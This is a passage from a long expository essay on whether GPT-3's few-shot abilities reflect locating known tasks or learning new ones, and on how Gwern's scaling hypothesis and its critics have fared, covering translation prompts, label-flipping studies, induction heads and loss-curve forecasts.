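Translation is a cleaner test because no one could learn French from a few dozen sentences. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested whether GPT-3 needed examples to translate French into English. They used Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller models in OpenAI's API, which they took to be the versions with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The scores below are in BLEU.

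| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Curie scored more than five points higher with a prompt that only named the two languages than with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding ten examples to the new format raised its score by a tenth of a point. In the last prompt in the table, a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". That prompt also scored higher than OpenAI's ten-example prompt on both models. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples in such cases locate a task the model has already learned.

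A single example lowered the scores under the new format. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model often treated the example as part of a continuing story, so its content appeared in the next translation. Ten examples make it much clearer that the pairs are independent.

OpenAI had reported 36.4 and 38.3 for its models of those sizes with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not run 64 examples through the API, and their attempts to reproduce OpenAI's one-shot scores also fell well short, possibly because the API had changed or they had guessed the model sizes wrong. They therefore showed that a better zero-shot prompt can match ten examples, but not that it can match the best few-shot result. They also tested only one language pair in detail, though they report that simple format changes improved many of OpenAI's other weak zero-shot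 prompts.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer, continued this work in a blog post that nostalgebraist summarises. When the model did badly on a zero-shot prompt, it had often produced no translation, only a blank line, another French sentence, or the same sentence again. Such outputs score close to zero, and an average score can't distinguish a mediocre translator from a good one that often fails to start. Janus's results seemed to confirm that when the model did translate, its translations were about as good without examples as with them. Janus also compared prompts with no task information, prompts with an instruction, and prompts with examples. Larger models got more of their total improvement from the instruction and less from the examples.

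### Sorting five integers

Janus reported another case in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay. GPT-3 correctly sorted lists of five integers 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like Python documentation and code. The Python prompt contained no more information about how to sort. Janus therefore argued that learning from the prompt cannot explain GPT-3's success, and that the model must already have had the ability but failed to use it under the other prompts.

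nostalgebraist accepted the numbers but doubted that there was a sorting procedure to locate. The model might instead hold compressed memories of many programming tutorials, each with a short list before and after sorting, and average over them. That would explain why success depended so much on the style of the prompt. Both accounts place the source of the ability in training. They disagree about whether it deserves to be called sorting, which would matter for longer lists or unusual items.

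Janus did not give the number of lists tested. The result also mostly fails to carry over to davinci-002, a later OpenAI base model. That model sorts five numbers reliably with any of these prompts. On lists of ten, it gets about 60% right with either zero-shot prompt and about 25% with 32 examples. The Python style therefore no longer helps, and the examples lower accuracy. Correct examples should not have this effect if the model could already sort and only needed to know that sorting was the task.

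Janus accepted that GPT-3 learns from prompts. Any model that continues a long story sensibly has to take in new information, such as the personality of a character who exists nowhere else. Janus thought "meta-learning" was a real ability but a misleading description of what happens in tasks like translation.

### Location as Bayesian inference

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea of location a mathematical form. They supposed that every training document has a hidden concept that shapes its text, so a model has to infer the concept in order to predict the next word well. Given a prompt full of examples, the model does the same and infers what they have in common. With "task" in place of "concept", the prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

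P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, question) · P(task | prompt)

Bayes' rule supplies the weights. If the examples are independent once the task is fixed,

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) · P(example 1 | task) · … · P(example k | task)

Suppose a model sees "cheese =>" and considers only two possible tasks. It gives translating into French a prior probability of 10% and naming a related English word 90%. If the task is translation, it writes "fromage" with probability 80%, and otherwise never, so the overall probability of "fromage" is 8%. Suppose the prompt also includes the example "sea otter => loutre de mer", which is 100 times as likely if the task is translation. The odds of translation then rise from 1:9 to 100:9, and the probability of "fromage" rises to about 73%. Another example of equal strength would multiply the odds by 100 again.

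| Examples | P(translation) | P("fromage") |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

The probability of a correct answer rises tenfold, though the model's French has not improved. That probability cannot exceed 0.8, the model's accuracy when it attempts a translation, which depends on the weights. An instruction that raised the probability of attempting a translation to 0.95 would raise the probability of a correct answer to 0.76 without any examples, much as Reynolds and McDonell found with their prompts.

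The same arithmetic partly answers nostalgebraist's question about the fiftieth sum. Suppose the training text contains sums by careful writers, who are always right, and by careless ones, who are right 80% of the time. Each correct sum in the prompt multiplies the odds on a careful writer by 1.25. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 9, so examples after the first are still informative even when the task is obvious. By the fiftieth, the odds have grown by a factor of tens of thousands, and an ideal reasoner has almost nothing left to learn. If GPT-3 was still improving at that point, the reason is how the network works rather than what the examples imply.

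Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model would identify the right concept as examples accumulate, even though a prompt made of unrelated examples doesn't resemble an ordinary document. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, added bounds on how many examples are enough when the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying the task than about learning it. That conclusion depends heavily on the setting, because the training mixture already contains the tasks to be identified.

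Bayesian inference can also describe learning. A statistician who fits a line to ten points is choosing among infinitely many lines, and no one would say that the right one was "already there". Researchers have trained small transformers, the type of network GPT-3 uses, only on examples of linear functions, and the networks could then fit new functions from examples in the prompt. Whether this counts as locating a known task depends on whether the task is "this particular line" or "fitting lines". It is more useful to ask how broad a range of possibilities the model can choose among.

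*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies whether small models trained on mixtures of tasks use the examples in a prompt to identify a familiar task or to learn a new one. The first strategy treats the task as one of those seen in training. The second treats it as any member of the wider family from which those tasks were drawn, so it may be new. The models' behaviour closely matched a weighted blend of the two strategies. The balance between them changed during training according to how well each strategy predicted the text and how complicated it was to represent. On this account, the same network can both identify and learn tasks, and training on more varied tasks pushes it towards learning.

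It is less clear which data best encourage learning. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found a theoretical trade-off. A heavy-tailed distribution, in which unusual tasks are fairly common, helps a model select the right task when the prompt is unlike its training data, but it worsens generalisation, especially when data are scarce. Their experiments used mathematical processes, not natural language, so the size of the effect in a model like GPT-3 is unknown.

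### Wrong labels

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong answers in those examples should hurt its performance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports a test of this on classification and multiple-choice tasks, with a dozen models that included GPT-3. Performance fell only slightly when Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct answer in each example with one picked at random from the possible answers, which meant that a glowing film review might be labeled "negative".

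Other features of the examples mattered more. The models did worse when the prompt did not show the set of possible labels, when the example inputs were a different kind of text from the test question, or when the examples were not formatted as an input followed by a label. They did significantly better with random English words as labels than with no labels. These results fit the view that examples identify a task rather than teach it. A list of reviews marked "positive" and "negative" identifies the task as sentiment classification, even if half of the marks are wrong, and the model then relies on what it learned about sentiment in pretraining.

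*Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) reports a similar asymmetry for translation, an open-answer task. Corrupting only the source sentences in the examples had surprisingly little effect, while corrupting only the target sentences could drastically reduce quality. The examples apparently had to show what good output looks like, but not how it corresponds to the input.

Later work qualified the finding about random labels. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that the importance of correct labels varied widely between datasets and set-ups, which an average conceals. Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can learn from labels. In a task with two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the examples give no consistent evidence for any rule that competes with the one the model has already learned.

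Flipping every label removes that weakness. Good reviews in the prompt are then consistently labelled "negative", so a model that follows the examples will score below chance when its answers are marked in the usual way. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports this experiment for several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models mostly ignored the flipped labels and gave the conventional answers, while the largest followed the prompt and scored well below 50%. Large models were also better at tasks whose labels had no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", where only the examples show which label goes with which kind of input. Instruction tuning made models better at using meaningless labels but less willing to follow flipped ones.

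These results are the best evidence for the GPT-3 paper's suggestion that larger models learn more from their prompts. An awkward zero-shot prompt can't explain them, because the comparison is between different sets of examples. But what the models learn is modest, since a model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad only has to swap the two labels or attach new ones.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using GPT-3 and two families of open models. They used random labels to measure how well a model did by recognising the task alone, and arbitrary symbols as labels to measure how well it could learn a mapping that its training could not have supplied. Recognition alone gave decent scores but improved little with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with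 both. The disagreement could be reconciled if examples mostly help small models identify the task, and learning accounts for more of the benefit as models grow.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a mechanism inside the network that can pick up arbitrary pairings from a prompt. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that raises the probability of B when the text contains A followed by B, and later A again.

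Repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, such as token A followed by token B, takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so B is marked "preceded by A". When A appears again, the later head finds the token with that mark, B, and copies it. This works even if A and B never occurred together in training, so it is a general, though very simple, skill for using information that exists only in the prompt.

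Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed during a short period early on, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which can't combine heads across layers, did not go through this change. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their ability to use context, but the evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. Some induction heads in larger models also matched loosely, linking a phrase to its translation or a new item to others in its category. Such heads could support few-shot classification by finding the most similar example and copying its label.

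"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens of a text, rather than by few-shot scores. After an early change in training, this difference stayed at a similar value, about 0.4, in models of very different sizes. Larger models predicted both tokens better, but by this measure they did not gain more from context. The result does not refute the GPT-3 paper, since predicting everyday text is a different task from continuing a list of solved puzzles, but it shows that whether larger models learn more from context depends on how that learning is measured.

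*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) extended the idea to a harder problem. Each prompt contained strings from a different artificial language with a simple grammar the model had not seen, and the model had to work out which strings could come next. Transformers did better than other kinds of network. Their success relied partly on induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one and count which tokens followed.

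*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed more generally that, for a transformer block, adding context to the input has the same effect as leaving the context out and making a small, structured change to the block's weights. So a prompt can act like a brief round of training, although the stored weights stay fixed. But the equivalence holds for any context, including one that contains only the labels "French:" and "English:", so it shows how a network could learn from a prompt but not that it learned anything in a given case.

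### Tests on formal tasks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the most extensive recent test of whether models learn from the examples in a prompt. It starts from a standard definition in learning theory, under which a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error rate stays below some bound, even on questions drawn from a different distribution than the examples. This definition does not require the weights to change, so in-context learning can qualify, and experiments can test whether it does.

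de Wynter chose nine tasks with answers that a program can check, and wrote them in artificial alphabets so that the models would have to rely on the examples. In one, the model had to say whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros. In others it had to check a path through a maze or the balance of a vending machine. Four models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o among them, saw up to 100 examples and made 1.89 million test predictions each.

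Accuracy rose steadily with more examples and on average peaked at 50 to 100. Replacing the words of the task description with random ones made little difference once there were enough examples. Both results conflict with the view that examples only locate a task the model already knows. If that view were right, a few examples would be enough, and a clear description would work better than random words.

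The models did not learn the rules either. Their accuracy dropped as the test questions became less like the examples, especially when they were prompted to reason step by step or had optimised their own instructions. Someone who understood the rule "an even number of zeros" would apply it just as well to an unusual mix of strings. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%, and on half of the tasks simple conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because the models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt. The study left out reasoning models, so its results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

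In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between researchers who attribute in-context learning to memorised data and those who think models develop a real symbolic algorithm. Their own experiments support an intermediate view, in which in-context learning goes beyond memorising but falls short of an algorithm that works independently of the training data.

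### Which tasks fall on which side

In translation and factual questions, the examples identify a task the model has already learned, because they are far too few to carry the required knowledge. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (Garcia, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case. Given five high-quality example translations, a model trained only on unpaired text beat the best system in a 2021 competition for translating English news into Chinese. Five examples can show a model what style and quality to aim for, but they are too few to teach it Chinese. In classification with familiar labels, the examples also mostly identify the task, though the model learns something from them about where the boundary between two labels lies.

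Learning is the better description when the prompt contains something the model could not have known, such as nonsense labels or invented words. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". All five of the sentences it produced were at least plausible. It already knew how to use a word after reading a definition, but the meaning was new. nostalgebraist thought this more remarkable than most of the paper and could not see why OpenAI had tried so few words. Another case comes from *who models the models that model models*, a LessWrong post in which GPT-3 had to sort iris flowers into species from lines of bare numbers. One commenter on the post had expected it to fail badly and was surprised that it coped, apparently better at larger sizes. The iris measurements are among the best-known data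 in statistics, so memorization may have helped.

Arithmetic, sorting and the word puzzles lie in between. The model learns the component skills in training, and the examples make it combine them or use them more reliably. The sums and word puzzles produced most of the late widening in the average few-shot gap, so this middle group matters more than its size suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes examples as activating the right part of a model's stored knowledge, and adds that in-context learning first emerged at around 100 billion parameters. That figure is clearly too high for identifying a task, since much smaller models already gained a great deal from examples in translation. Learning an arbitrary mapping from the prompt did emerge later and depended more on model size.

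## The scaling hypothesis and what GPT-3 added to it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging simple neural networks, along with their data and compute, is enough to produce increasingly general intelligence. It is much older than GPT-3. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. In a 2020 essay, Gwern names Moravec among the few people who had expected anything like the progress of the 2010s. Most researchers still thought the idea naive. Gwern argued that GPT-3 should change their minds, in large part because of its in-context learning.

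### The strong and weak versions

The strong scaling hypothesis, as Gwern states it, is that researchers need only find an architecture that works fairly uniformly across problems, as the brain seems to, and then train ever larger networks. Candidates include attention and convolutions. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the training data, without anyone having to design separate modules for memory or planning. Gwern thought OpenAI was betting its future on this hypothesis.

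The weak scaling hypothesis is Gwern's name for what DeepMind, then OpenAI's main rival, seemed to believe. Gwern inferred this view from DeepMind's research and public remarks. It holds that general intelligence depends on finding the right algorithms, in effect by rebuilding the mammalian brain one function at a time, and that each piece improves with scale once someone has invented it. It also holds that no special ingredient separates people from rats, so anyone who had built a rat-level system could reach human level by enlarging it.

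The weak and strong versions of the scaling hypothesis both predict that a larger language model will predict text better, so a falling loss does not favour either. They differ on abilities such as learning to learn, which Gwern lists among the basic problems every animal brain has to solve. Under the weak version, someone must build that ability. If it appears in a network that OpenAI trained only to predict text, that is evidence for the strong version.

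People also used the term more loosely. A LessWrong question, *how would the scaling hypothesis change things*, asked readers to suppose that current deep learning techniques would reach human-level AI and beyond, given more compute, more data and "perhaps some relatively minor improvements". This version of the hypothesis is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how large an improvement can be and still count as minor.

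### Gwern's argument

The essay is long and discursive, but the argument rests on five premises:

1. The loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow.
2. The last reductions in loss require reasoning and knowledge of the world.
3. Large networks trained on varied data find general solutions, because memorising becomes too costly.
4. GPT-3's in-context learning shows this happening in practice.
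5. The curves had not bent at GPT-3's size, so larger models should go further.

The first premise is the power law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, and at the time there was little reason to dispute it over the range they tested.

Gwern describes what a network has to learn to lower its loss, which is measured in bits per character. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to between 3 and 4. Below 3, the model has learned which words tend to occur together, and at around 2 its sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. The intermediate figures are illustrative and come from Gwern's experience watching small networks train.

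Late in this process, large differences in understanding make small differences to the loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't understand gendered pronouns, and so gives "he" and "she" equal probability, adds one bit to its loss on the sentence. Averaged over 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is still alive reduces the average loss even less. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can improve further only by learning such things, and Gwern concludes that ideal prediction requires true understanding.

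That conclusion is about an ideal predictor, and Gwern admits never finding it convincing on its own. Even if reasoning would lower the loss, training might not produce it. The world might not contain enough text for a network to learn the subtle things. A network might also use all its capacity to absorb more facts, or its architecture might be incapable of abstraction.

The third premise is meant to close that gap. Gwern pictures a large network as containing a vast number of smaller candidate solutions. Solutions that memorise are learned quickly and do well early in training, but they have to become enormous to fit more varied data, and more general solutions then do better. Something similar had happened with agents trained to play video games. Those trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and did worse on others, while those trained on thousands began to cope with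 levels they had never seen.

A network could add by memorising a table of sums or by learning a general procedure. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. For numbers below 1,000 it has a million, and each further digit multiplies the size by 100. A procedure for adding digit by digit stays the same length. Gwern guesses that a network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure would take up. If so, GPT-3's perfect few-shot score on two-digit addition is no evidence of a general procedure, because a table would take up no more space.

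Three-digit addition is better evidence. GPT-3 got most of the sums right when given examples, and when Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the test problems, they found only 17. But its accuracy falls steeply on four-digit sums, which should not happen if it has learned the general method and can apply it reliably. Gwern blames part of the failure on the tokeniser, which cuts long numbers into irregular pieces, and reports that writing the numbers with commas markedly improves five-digit addition. GPT-3 evidently did more than memorise sums, though it is less clear how much more.

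### What the few-shot results contribute

The few-shot results bear most directly on the fourth premise, that in-context learning shows general solutions emerging in practice. They don't measure the loss, and they can't show what an ideal predictor would have to know. Gwern argues that the training text contained so many tasks, each varying slightly between documents, that learning them separately became harder than learning how to pick up a task. GPT-2 was apparently too small, or trained too briefly, to learn this.

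Before GPT-3, researchers thought they had seen other systems learn to learn without being designed to. Matthew Botvinick, whose group at DeepMind had found this in agents, said that it "just happens" when a system with memory trains on a series of related tasks, whatever its architecture. GPT-3 seemed to extend the finding from small artificial problems to ordinary language.

Rohin Shah drew a similar lesson in the *Alignment Newsletter* issue titled "Meta learning by GPT-3". Shah had long heard people speculate quietly that training on diverse enough tasks would produce a general ability to adapt to new ones, and called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of that idea. Shah was puzzled that the model needed so many examples of something as familiar as addition, but noted that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score, which suggested that some general ability was getting stronger.

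The fourth premise supports the strong version only to the extent that GPT-3 was learning from its prompts. Translation and trivia provide little support, because a model that already knows French and needs a hint to use it has not learned to learn. Gwern's support comes from tasks that put something new in the prompt, such as an invented word or an arbitrary label. Even on those tasks, what the models learned fell far short of the general learning ability that the strong version needs.

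The fifth premise surprised Gwern too. Results from earlier large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had suggested that returns were starting to diminish, and Gwern had expected that going beyond about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its performance stayed close to the forecast. That is good evidence that the gains from scaling were not about to stop, but much weaker evidence about what happens after another thousandfold increase in compute.

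### The loss figures

Gwern's essay lists a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 1.73 for GPT-3, and projects 1.24 for a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. Gwern then asks what a further drop of about 30% would bring, if GPT-3 gained so much from a drop of about 50%.

The first figure is in different units from the other two. Gwern took GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 and calculated log₂ 10 = 3.32, which is a loss in bits. The figures for GPT-3 and its successor come from a formula that OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 models,

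L(C) = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations per second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 of them. The formula appears to use natural logarithms, the usual convention in this literature, and in those units GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30.

| Model | Gwern's figure | In natural-log units | Perplexity | Cut from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
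| GPT-2 | 3.3 | 2.30 | 10 | |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 5.7 | 25% |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.24 | 3.5 | 28% |

There are two reasons to trust the correction. Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, read the losses of the eight GPT-3 models off OpenAI's graph and estimated a loss of 2.2 for the one closest in size to GPT-2, near 2.30 and far from 3.3. The halving also conflicts with the formula. Brown and colleagues say that a model of GPT-2's size took tens of petaflop/s-days to train and GPT-3 took several thousand, roughly a hundred times as much. According to the formula, that increase should lower the loss by about 20%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute.

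GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, and the "halving" in the essay is mostly a change of units. The quarter is approximate because the two models' losses come from different test texts. The mistake made Gwern's case look weaker than it was. The original figures suggest that the next thousandfold increase would lower the loss much less than the last step did, while the corrected figures suggest it would lower the loss slightly more. The correction also means that GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern believed.

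The projection of 1.24 is less certain, because the formula has no minimum loss. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, from its work on a model called Chinchilla, includes a minimum of 1.69. In the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden was surprised that this minimum was so high. Losses measured on different texts with different tokenisers aren't directly comparable, so 1.69 doesn't refute the projection. But it does suggest that a pure power law becomes too optimistic at some point, possibly before the thousandfold increase.

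Gwern also estimated when a model would predict text as well as a person. Human scores were scarce, but Gwern's best guess was that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. By the formula, matching a person would then take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible. It is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.7 bits per character for people. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is 2.5 bits per token, or roughly 0.6 bits per character at a little over four characters per token, so by that measure GPT-3 already predicted text better than people.

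The comparison is crude because the human estimates go back to experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text, while GPT-3's loss is an average over mostly web pages, some of them very repetitive. But if GPT-3's average loss was anywhere near the human level while it still could not spell a word backwards, then human-level loss is a poor marker of human-level reasoning. A model can memorize more names and stock phrases than any person, which can offset a good deal of bad reasoning in the average. This weakens the second premise, because although reasoning does lower the loss, other things can lower it too.

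### How fast does a falling loss make models smarter?

In 2021 nostalgebraist granted most of this argument, agreeing that the loss would keep falling as people spent more on compute and data, that someone would spend the money, and that the loss might fall all the way to the randomness inherent in text. A model that predicted all text perfectly would, nostalgebraist agreed, need a large share of all human abilities, since it would have to continue an advanced mathematics textbook or both sides of an argument between economists.

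Nostalgebraist disputed how quickly intelligence grows with compute. Even if enough compute eventually turns a language model into a general intelligence, that matters a great deal if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, but not at all if it takes 10^100 times. The power law can't distinguish these cases because it gives the loss and not the abilities that come with it. Gwern concedes this in the essay, answering "I don't know" to the question of what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, and "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone knew.

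On nostalgebraist's reading, the enthusiasts' case that scaling improves models at a useful speed rested only on the observation that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. The evidence for that was poor. Larger models get better both at doing tasks and at guessing which task the prompt's author intended, so rising few-shot scores exaggerate the growth in ability. Any one score can also understate what the model can do.

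BERT-Large is a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most of the tasks where the GPT-3 paper compares them, fine-tuned BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 did with examples in its prompt. From this, nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-3 could do far more than its scores showed or the 500-fold increase in size had added very little, and more prompting could not settle which.

One reply is nostalgebraist's own, from a note added that November. Researchers had by then developed P-tuning, which trains the prompt itself, and it made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. That made it less likely that the GPT design was simply worse, although nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. The other reply is that the two achievements differ in kind. Finnveden would not have been very impressed by a fine-tuned model reaching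 human level on any one of these tests, but would have been much more impressed by a single model that did so on nearly all of them from at most 100 examples each. A narrow model has more chance to exploit quirks in a large training set. BERT's scores therefore weaken the evidence that GPT-3 had abilities no small model could match, but they are not evidence against its generality.

nostalgebraist's other ground was personal experience. After reading tens of thousands of passages by models of many sizes, the blogger thought that larger ones went for longer before writing something senseless, and that the senseless parts were as bad as ever. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies, reappears alive in a hospital wing, and gives way to a cheerful film review. Gwern had measured progress by how many samples it took to find one worth showing. For poems, that fell from between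 50 and 100 with the largest GPT-2 to about five with GPT-3. nostalgebraist replied that someone who gets half marks in a mathematics test may know half the material, or may know all of it and fail at random, and that Gwern's ratio can't tell these apart.

This is a fair point about what the models understood, but it is weaker evidence about what they would become able to do. A model that makes mistakes a tenth as often can work for ten times as long between them. Many valuable tasks are long, so this improvement can matter a great deal even if every mistake is still absurd.

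### Eight models of one design

All eight GPT-3 models share one architecture and one mixture of training text. Comparing them can show that this design improved with size, but not that the choice of architecture hardly matters once an adequate one exists, which is also part of the strong hypothesis. Gwern suspected that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, would have worked too, only less efficiently. The comparison can't test this because all eight models are transformers. It also can't show that varied data caused the in-context learning, because every model was trained on the same variety.

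The straight line on OpenAI's graph described models trained with one recipe, which was not the best available. DeepMind's Chinchilla work recommended about 21 training tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had 1.7. As one commenter on Finnveden's 2022 post noted, the older scaling laws correctly described how models trained that way improve, but that way of training was suboptimal. This was mostly favorable to the scaling hypothesis, because it meant that the same compute could produce better models. It also meant that part of the apparent effect of scale reflected how OpenAI divided its compute between model size and training data.

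GPT-3's results were also little evidence for either the strong or the weak version over the other beyond text. Someone who held the weak version could accept every graph in the paper and reply that OpenAI had found the right algorithm for language, but that the other necessary algorithms were still missing.

### Extending the benchmark curves

Finnveden tried to turn the benchmark results into a forecast. The first step was to put all the scores on a common scale:

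normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test with two options and a maximum of 100%, an accuracy of 75% becomes a normalized score of 0.5. Some maximums were guesses, such as 55 BLEU for translation. Finnveden then averaged the few-shot scores within each of the paper's 11 categories and gave each category equal weight. Most of the sharp acceleration in OpenAI's average disappears when arithmetic counts as one of 11 categories.

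The horizontal axis was loss rather than parameter count, because the small models had been trained on far more data than was efficient for their size, and a plot against size would have underestimated the benefit of enlarging a well-trained model. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and used the older scaling laws to convert loss into compute. The straight lines were probably too optimistic near the top of the scale, and the S-curves were, if anything, too pessimistic.

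GPT-3 performed about as well as the trend in smaller models predicted. This fits the strong scaling hypothesis but gives no sign of a special threshold at 175 billion parameters. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that simply scaling the same models would more likely than not achieve them within five or six. In Finnveden's view, a system with such scores could easily automate much customer service and routine assistant work, but would probably still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

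The first check came in April 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model trained on 780 billion tokens with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Its average score landed on the S-curve trend. Its scores were above the trend on SuperGLUE, on it for reading and common-sense questions, and below it for trivia, sentence completion and pronoun puzzles. Finnveden considered the match weak evidence because the categories were weighted arbitrarily. Google also claimed to have improved its methods since GPT-3, so a score on the trend line meant that scale alone had improved performance a little less than forecast. GPT-4's published scores in 2023 covered only four of the benchmarks, and their average was again close to the trend.

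This is a good record for AI forecasts, but it covers only a small increase in scale. Both later models were well within two orders of magnitude of GPT-3, so they did not test the main prediction about where the scores would top out. By 2022, Finnveden expected little more from these benchmarks because several were almost solved, and looked to harder ones.

### How the hypothesis has fared

Two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the scaling curves had still not bent, which vindicated Gwern's earlier view of the technology. But Gwern had misjudged the companies. The 2020 essay said many organisations were unlikely to change their approach, let alone start an arms race, yet by 2022 Facebook, DeepMind and Google had all built large language models.

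In the 2022 essay, Gwern also made predictions for the next two years, and later annotated them. Gwern considers the most important error to be the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their best models directly. ChatGPT, released that November, ended that caution. Gwern did better in naming mathematics as a field that might be close to a sudden advance.

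Two of the predictions tested scale more directly. Gwern expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause mistakes, without special defences. In 2025 Gwern marked this as not yet proven, partly because researchers had turned to smaller models. Gwern also expected that large models would be able to keep learning throughout their use, and later wrote that research strongly supported this but that nobody yet did it in practice.

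The sceptics' forecasts have done worse. One person who answered the LessWrong question expected "a wall of diminishing returns soon", but models have kept improving. nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", meaning that they would automate routine work with language but remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and be smart only in the ways GPT-2 already was. The prediction about impact has held up, but the one about reasoning has not, since AI systems have now proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

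### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Today's systems are an imperfect test of the argument Gwern made in 2020, because developers have changed more than the scale. They trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but they train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. A correct proof earns a reward even if it is nothing like typical web text. This trains problem-solving directly, whereas Gwern's second premise relied on problem-solving appearing as a by-product of better prediction.

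Developers also use far more compute on each answer. GPT-3 usually had to give the result of a sum immediately, whereas a reasoning model can first write thousands of tokens of working, or make many attempts. If a model solves a certain problem on 10% of its tries and a program can recognise a correct solution, then twenty independent tries raise its success rate to 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The model's weights and its loss on ordinary text stay the same, so this kind of improvement in a benchmark score doesn't measure the benefits of a larger network.

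How much this matters depends on the version of the hypothesis. The strong version covers simple learning algorithms in general. In his essay, Gwern expected large text models to become components of reinforcement learning systems, and he described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning on top of large, simple networks, which is close to what happened. The past six years strongly support the hypothesis read this way. They give much less clear support to the narrower claim that predicting text at ever larger scale is sufficient by itself. nostalgebraist doubted that narrower claim, but allowed that language models might one day be parts of a general intelligence.

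The two explanations are also hard to separate because they interact. Reinforcement learning can only reward a good solution if the model sometimes produces one, and a larger base model will do so more often. A proper test would give base models of several sizes the same reinforcement learning and the same budget for each answer, then compare the results. Benchmark scores for finished systems can't separate the two explanations because developers changed model size, reinforcement learning and answer budget together.

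## Abilities that appear with scale without being designed or predicted

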